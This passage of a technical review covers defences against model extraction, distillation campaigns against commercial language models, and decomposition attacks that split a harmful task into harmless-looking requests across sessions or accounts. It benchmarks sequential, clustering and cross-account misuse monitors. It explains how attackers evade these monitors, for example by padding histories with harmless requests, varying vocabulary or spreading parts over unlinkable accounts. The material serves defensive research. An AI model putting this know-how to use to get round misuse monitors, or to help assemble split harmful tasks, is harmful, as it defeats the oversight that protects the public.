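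The filter also works only if the copier doesn't know what the model is for. Someone who wants to copy a bird classifier can collect photographs of birds, and their queries will then look like any other customer's. Atli and colleagues conclude that the filter would do no better than chance against such a copier, and that every method that looks for unusual inputs has the same limit. They argued this without testing it, but it is hard to see how a filter could tell the copier's pictures from other customers' if both come from the same source.

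Returning only labels sometimes made copying harder. Accuracy fell from 54.8 to 18.0 percent for the copied bird model, but only from 92.4 to 91.6 percent for the copied traffic-sign model.

### A limit on defences that only observe queries

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied defences that judge clients by their queries alone. Such a defence is complete if it lets harmless clients use the model freely, and sound if it stops clients who would otherwise reconstruct the model. Karchmer proved that, if a common assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient defence of this kind can be both sound and even weakly complete for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input, and "polynomial size" means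 that the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

The assumption is that learning parity with noise is hard. Take a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits. Each example consists of a random string $a$ and the bit

$$b = \langle a, s\rangle + e \pmod 2,$$

where $\langle a,s\rangle$ counts the positions at which both strings have a 1, and $e$ is usually 0 but sometimes 1, which flips the answer. If $s$ is 1101 and $a$ is 1011, for example, they share two 1s, so $b$ is 0 unless noise flips it. Without noise, anyone could find $s$ from slightly more than $n$ examples by solving linear equations. With noise, no fast method is known. Karchmer needs the strong form of the assumption, in which even an algorithm whose running time grows as $2^{n^c}$, for some constant $c$ above 0, fails.

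If the problem is that hard, a copier can use secret bits to make queries that look random to everyone else, yet still work out the model from the answers. An efficient detector that flagged these queries noticeably more often than truly random ones would be a fast way to tell the two apart, which the assumed hardness of the problem rules out. Any efficient detector must therefore flag the copier about as rarely as it flags a harmless client who sends random queries.

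The theorem means that nobody can prove a general guarantee for defences of this type without excluding small decision trees, a simple and widely used kind of model. It doesn't show that anyone can copy a large neural network unnoticed, since small decision trees can't be expected to compute what such networks do. Random strings would also look odd among the photographs or questions a service receives. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that alter the model's answers or use information from outside the queries, such as who pays for an account.

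### Distillation of language models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude. These figures are Anthropic's own.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What the queries were after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions |
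| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace each account it bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

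The queries also differed in content from those used to copy image classifiers, which typically cover a broad range of inputs. According to Anthropic, they came in huge numbers, concentrated on a few valuable abilities and repeated the same structure with variations. An honest company that runs one template on thousands of documents would send similar queries, and Anthropic's post gives no false positive rate. Synchronised timing and shared payment methods, among other signals, linked the accounts to one another. To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

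Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect distillation traffic and tools to find coordinated accounts, and by tightening checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers had often exploited. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but still counted 13 million exchanges in the campaign.

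Google had described a smaller case eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but doesn't say how many accounts sent the prompts. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and says it has defences that can make a copy trained on Gemini's answers perform worse.

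On the same day, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, as The News reported. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as having detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Neither report gives the number of accounts or exchanges.

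In September, three US agencies made similar accusations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider could detect the whole operation. The agencies also say the companies checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures, so they may soon notice defences that secretly make answers worse.

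### Disputes and missing numbers

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the American companies of training on others' data without permission. Those accusations affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not whether the campaigns took place.

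Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but its post describes the evidence only in general terms, so outsiders can't check it. The company also uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which gives it a reason to stress the campaigns' size. The agencies' advisory is further evidence that large-scale distillation took place, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

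Even accurate figures for detected campaigns don't measure how many the companies missed. A copier who used fewer accounts, varied the prompts and paid for each account separately might not be counted.

The same gap affects the latest claim of success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. If that estimate covers only traffic that Anthropic can recognise, the measured amount would also fall when distillers learn to disguise themselves better. Even a true reduction of 99 percent might leave enough data for a small campaign, since one percent of 16 million exchanges is 160,000, slightly more than the minimum Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

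## Detecting misuse spread over many requests to a language model

Someone distilling a model needs many of its answers, but someone who wants help with a single harmful task may need only a few. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the harmful task into requests that each look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers elsewhere.

Suppose a model refuses a forbidden task, but the task has four parts, A, B, C and D, that each have ordinary uses. One day, an attacker sends a separate request for each part, and for each part nine unrelated customers send the same text. A safeguard that judges one request at a time has to treat all ten requests for part A alike. A better classifier can't distinguish them either, because they differ only in what each person will do with the answer.

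*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case from an OpenAI report in which fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities. At each step, they used language models for tasks that honest applicants also request, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions.

### How much splitting helps the attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wanted to know how much a strong, well-guarded model adds to what an attacker can already do with a weak, unguarded one. Existing tests couldn't show this. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9 percent of the questions in a leading misuse test when asked directly, so an attacker had no refusal to get around. The team therefore built its own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, in four steps:

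1. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing multiple-choice questions into more harmful ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. The team kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer.
3. Of these, it kept the 1,227 that Claude refused to answer.
4. It then kept those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, and the team added some on cybersecurity.

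In the attack, a weak model splits each question, sends the parts to the strong model and works out an answer from the replies. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
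| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

With only 50 questions, chance could easily shift a figure by seven points, so most rows don't show whether jailbreaks or decomposition work better. The clear exception is GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other models, while splitting the questions still got the attacker half of the answers. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions that a model answers freely, so its benefit comes from getting past refusals.

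Not all the parts were as harmless as the definition requires. GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent, so judging one request at a time stopped many parts of these attacks, but the attacker could often manage without them.

### Judging a user instead of a prompt

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell parts of questions that models refuse from parts of similar questions that they answer. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

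| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed parts | Users sending decomposed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a ready-made filter | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| The same, fine-tuned on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |

For the last column, the detector judged a user's history of 10 to 400 requests. The simplest method is to read the latest requests, as many as fit in the classifier's input. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out. If one request in 50 is harmful, a window of 50 requests contains only one harmful request on average.

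The team's own defence keeps the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history and has a language model read them together. An old request can therefore stay among the 30 however many harmless ones follow it. But a long harmless history also contains requests that score highly by chance, and mixing more harmless requests into an attack still raised the false positive rate considerably with every classifier the team tried.

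The researchers report AUCs and curves instead of a single detection rate with its false positive rate. An AUC of 0.86 means that, given one case of misuse and one benign case, the detector ranks them in the wrong order about one time in seven. That is good enough to help choose which accounts to examine, but not to ban accounts automatically.

### Reading a conversation as it grows

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and others proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, a second language model that rereads the series of requests whenever a new one arrives and judges whether they add up to something harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this monitor's prompts and several other designs on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts in which a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task by calling tools such as email.

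They measured timing as well as detection. A flag counted as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harmful goal. For decomposition attacks, this window was typically ten messages long. The next table gives results with one open model, Gemma 4, as the monitor. The percentages in it were measured with the monitor limited to flagging at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

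| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in time | Prompt injection: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Whole conversation, the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
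| Requests and tool results, with a 2025 step-by-step prompt | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% | 0.585 | 22.0% | 0.0% |

Reading the history raised the share of decomposition attacks flagged from 78 to about 95 percent. But the result in the first row is surprisingly good. In many of these transcripts, the agent does something openly harmful well before the final step, so the test is easier than it would be if every step were harmless.

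Most of the flags that missed the window were early, often because the monitor reacted to preparatory steps. Of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, only one came before anything harmful had appeared, so an operator might still find the other 20 useful. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most models, although no harm could follow.

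The 10 percent false positive limit would be very impractical in real use. As with the image detectors, attacks are rare in real traffic, so nearly all flagged conversations would be harmless.

Sequential monitoring also takes more computation as conversations lengthen. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 70 messages, at 200 tokens per message, processes about 497,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 if it read each message once. Reusing earlier computation can avoid some of this work, and the monitor can be a much smaller model than the one it protects.

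A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a sequential monitor caught 306 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 12.1 percent, and flagged a slightly larger share of clean conversations, 15.1 percent. The paper's explanation is that every turn in a role-play attack can be polite, so a running score hardly rises. In contrast, *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a moderator model on dialogues that people had annotated for hidden intent. The moderator warns the main model, and the paper reports a 51.2 percent reduction in the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

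### Linking requests from different accounts

A sequential monitor can't connect the four parts of the example if each comes from a new account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test defences against it. A weaker open model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises on its own, but solved 37 to 40 percent of them by giving pieces to a stronger model, which never received the full task. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation, but only a fifth of the distributed ones.

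Their defence groups requests from all users by content, as the later detectors for image classifiers do:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into an embedding. The system compares it with the centre of each existing cluster and either adds it to the closest or starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. If the request itself is suspicious, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

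With a threshold of 1, for example, three conversations that score 0.4 each would together trigger a review, although none would alone. The system compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every past conversation, and about 99 percent of requests have almost no extra delay.

When the simulated traffic contained ten harmless conversations for each hostile one, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 percent at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each hostile one, the system caught 66 percent and the ordinary monitor 55 percent, at a false positive rate of about 1.5 percent. The hostile share of traffic on a large service is far smaller still, and the system's advantage shrinks as the proportion of harmless traffic grows.

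Six people with white-box access then attacked successive versions of the system for two months. They found that varying the vocabulary could scatter the pieces of one attack over several clusters, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The team changed the design to address both problems. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of a jailbreak when they switch accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues still expect that an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can get some of them through.

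*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account data. It trains an encoder to place the pieces of one harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second encoder, left untrained, keeps the system from treating harmless questions on related topics as parts of an attack. The paper reports that the system detected more than 76 percent of harmful tasks it hadn't trained on, with a false positive rate below 0.2 percent, and that adaptive attacks succeeded 18 percent of the time.

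### Splitting one history or merging many

Four months after *TwinGate*, its first author led a study with a much more pessimistic result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that a service can link through account data, timing or routing from requests whose answers one person combines. The service observes every request and all the links it can make from those data, but the person combines the answers outside the service.

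Suppose parts A, B, C and D come from four accounts, which could belong to one attacker or to four strangers. In both cases the service receives the same text from the same accounts in the same order, so any rule makes the same decisions. Examining the model's draft answers or internal activations doesn't help, because the service computes them from the same requests.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues analyse an ideal defender to find out how well any defence could do. This defender has the complete history, unlimited computing power and, optionally, exact knowledge of which part each request supplies. No real defence with the same information can do better, so any limit on the ideal defender also applies to real defences.

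In the example at the start of this section, 40 new accounts each request one part. Four of the accounts belong to the attacker, and the other 36 belong to 36 harmless customers. The defender can keep a separate history for each account or one history for all of them.

| Policy | Attacker's success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate histories | 100% | 0 of 36 |
| One shared history, refuse everyone who asks for D | 0% | 9 of 36 (25%) |
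| The shared policy with 4% probability, otherwise separate histories | 96% | 0.36 of 36 on average (1%) |

Separate histories split the attacker into four people who each know one part. A shared history merges 37 people into one who seems to be assembling the whole task, and nine harmless customers pay for it. The defender can only choose a point between these extremes. The study proves that, if nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from the others and the attacker gets one try, the lowest possible success rate is

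$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{b}{m}\right\},$$

where $b$ is the average number of harmless requests refused and $m$ is the number of harmless requests for the least popular part. Here $m$ is 9, and a budget of 1 percent allows $b = 0.36$. If only two harmless customers wanted part D, the same 1 percent budget would bring the attacker's success rate down to 85.5 percent. If nobody else wanted D, the defender could refuse it and stop the attack for free. A good defence would therefore look for the part with the fewest honest uses.

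Retries make things worse for the defender if every refused request counts. To stop an attacker who can try each part five times, the defender has to refuse all five attempts, and the harmless customers it refuses try again too. If the defender may refuse at most 1 percent of all harmless requests, the lowest attacker success rate it can achieve in the example rises from 96 to 99.2 percent. If the operator counts only customers who never get an answer, the study's formula gives 96 percent for any number of tries.

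The defender does much better if harmless customers are regulars, because it can serve the accounts it knows and refuse one necessary part to newcomers. In the study's data, such a rule stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8 percent of harmless requests for the same parts, compared with 17.5 percent when every customer was new. But under the same 1 percent limit, the attacker succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen.

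### How real defences compared

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defence at all, on 91 cybersecurity programming tasks with 365 parts. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts, called matched controls, along with ordinary unrelated traffic. A usable defence could refuse at most 1 percent of the matched controls and 0.5 percent of the unrelated requests. They set each threshold on separate tasks, and some defences then exceeded these limits in the test. In the table, each attacker has one attempt per part.

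| Defence | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Matched requests refused | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative reading | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
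| Exact knowledge of the parts, one shared history | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No defence within the limits did much better than having no defence. The low success rates in the fourth column came from refusing a large share of harmless customers.

The comparison puts the language-model defences at a disadvantage, though. To save money, the team gave them all the same small judge with two billion parameters. Several judges also read only the first 400 characters of each request, and the matched requests began with so much standard wording that the judges seldom reached the actual question. The zeros for clustering therefore don't show how well Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' own system would have done.

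The policy with exact knowledge is better evidence, because it makes no mistakes about what a request supplies. It stopped every attack when all accounts shared one history, but it also refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. When each account had its own history, it refused no one and stopped no attacks. Better language models therefore can't remove the trade-off between stopping attacks and avoiding these refusals.

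The study also checked that its tests could recognize a defence that works. In a favourable setting, the word-pattern filter let 8.75 percent of attacks succeed, and a method that matched requests to known parts let none succeed. After one retry, both success rates rose to almost 99 percent. Separately, an attacker who used a standard learning algorithm and saw only whether each request was allowed or blocked reached 99.4 percent success, compared with 47.2 percent for an attacker who never adjusted.

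Whether refusing 22 percent of matched requests is too much depends on how common those requests are. If one harmless request in a thousand asked for such a part, the exact policy would refuse about one harmless request in 4,500. An operator might accept that to prevent the most serious harms. But the refusals would affect the same few professions every day, and nobody has a complete list of dangerous tasks and their parts. The researchers chose the 1 percent limit and used synthetic data, so the study is stronger evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it would be in any real service.

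### What providers report

Model providers act on evidence from several sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report, summarized by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, on a cyber-espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The attackers used a program outside the model to divide the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later recognized the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and it banned the accounts involved. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that the report doesn't describe how the attackers had distributed the work over identities. The case is therefore evidence that a provider can link sessions, but not that it can link accounts whose owners hide the connection.

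In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026, shared payment methods and synchronized timing helped to link the accounts involved. Sun, Zhao and colleagues think a defence needs this kind of evidence, because it concerns who is asking rather than what they ask. Anthropic's Clio tool sorts millions of conversation snippets into clusters and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that it was presented without figures on how well it does this. Without detection and false positive rates, outsiders can't compare the providers' systems with the research prototypes.

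### The privacy objection

All these defences require the operator to keep a record of what people asked. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The longer the operator keeps these records, the more a leak, a court order or a curious employee could expose. Keeping only the most suspicious requests reduces the amount of data but not necessarily the harm, because questions about drugs, illness, violence or the law may be rated the most suspicious. A human reviewer may then read them because of a false alarm.

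Identity checks exclude people who lack documents or have good reason not to show them, and they link every question to the user's legal name.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that if records are kept only briefly, an attacker can wait until they are deleted, and that the operator need not store everything. The cluster system keeps suspicious conversations for later review, and *TwinGate* works without knowing who sent what, although it still has to keep a record of everyone's requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let customers prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. An operator could also require identification only for the most sensitive capabilities, so most customers would stay anonymous.

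Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that making accounts harder to obtain would help, since an attacker who switches accounts needs new payment details and may leave other traces. They are right, but decomposition needs few accounts. An attacker on a monitored image classifier could need hundreds of accounts to produce one adversarial input. The attack on the paper's own benchmark used at most twelve calls per question, so twelve accounts would be enough even with one call from each. If a verified account cost $100 on the black market, twelve would cost $1,200. That would deter casual misuse but hardly a well-funded group, so checking everyone's identity is hardest to justify as a defence against the attackers who worry people most.

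### After a detection

The mildest response is to refuse the request. The operator has to do this before the answer goes out, because it can't take back any part the attacker has already received. Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that a light check can finish while the model is still processing the request, so the customer needn't notice a delay. But the attacker also learns from each refusal which wording or account failed.

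In the user-level defence of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, the service denies all further requests from a user once it has flagged them. As with the image detectors, suspending an account needs stronger evidence than refusing a single request, because it takes more away from the user.

An operator can also use detected attacks to improve the filter, as *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed for jailbreaks. The operator watches for new attacks and quickly retrains the filter on a few examples and many variations generated from them, rather than trying to build a filter that withstands every future attack. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning a guard model this way substantially reduced the success of the observed kinds of jailbreak and some new kinds, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The later finding that attackers reuse variants across accounts gives the idea some support.

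The fine-tuning results on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses suggest that retraining a filter works less well against decomposition than against jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on examples of the attacks raised the filter's AUC by similar amounts for jailbreaks and for decomposed parts, but only to 0.76 for the parts. Changing the model itself, for example with circuit breakers, isn't an obvious solution, because the answers to the parts aren't harmful on their own.

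Retraining also requires someone to determine which flagged cases were real attacks. Refusing a request doesn't establish whether it was an attack, and at a 10 percent false positive rate nearly all the flags would be mistakes. An operator who trained on them without review would mostly teach the filter to refuse harmless customers.
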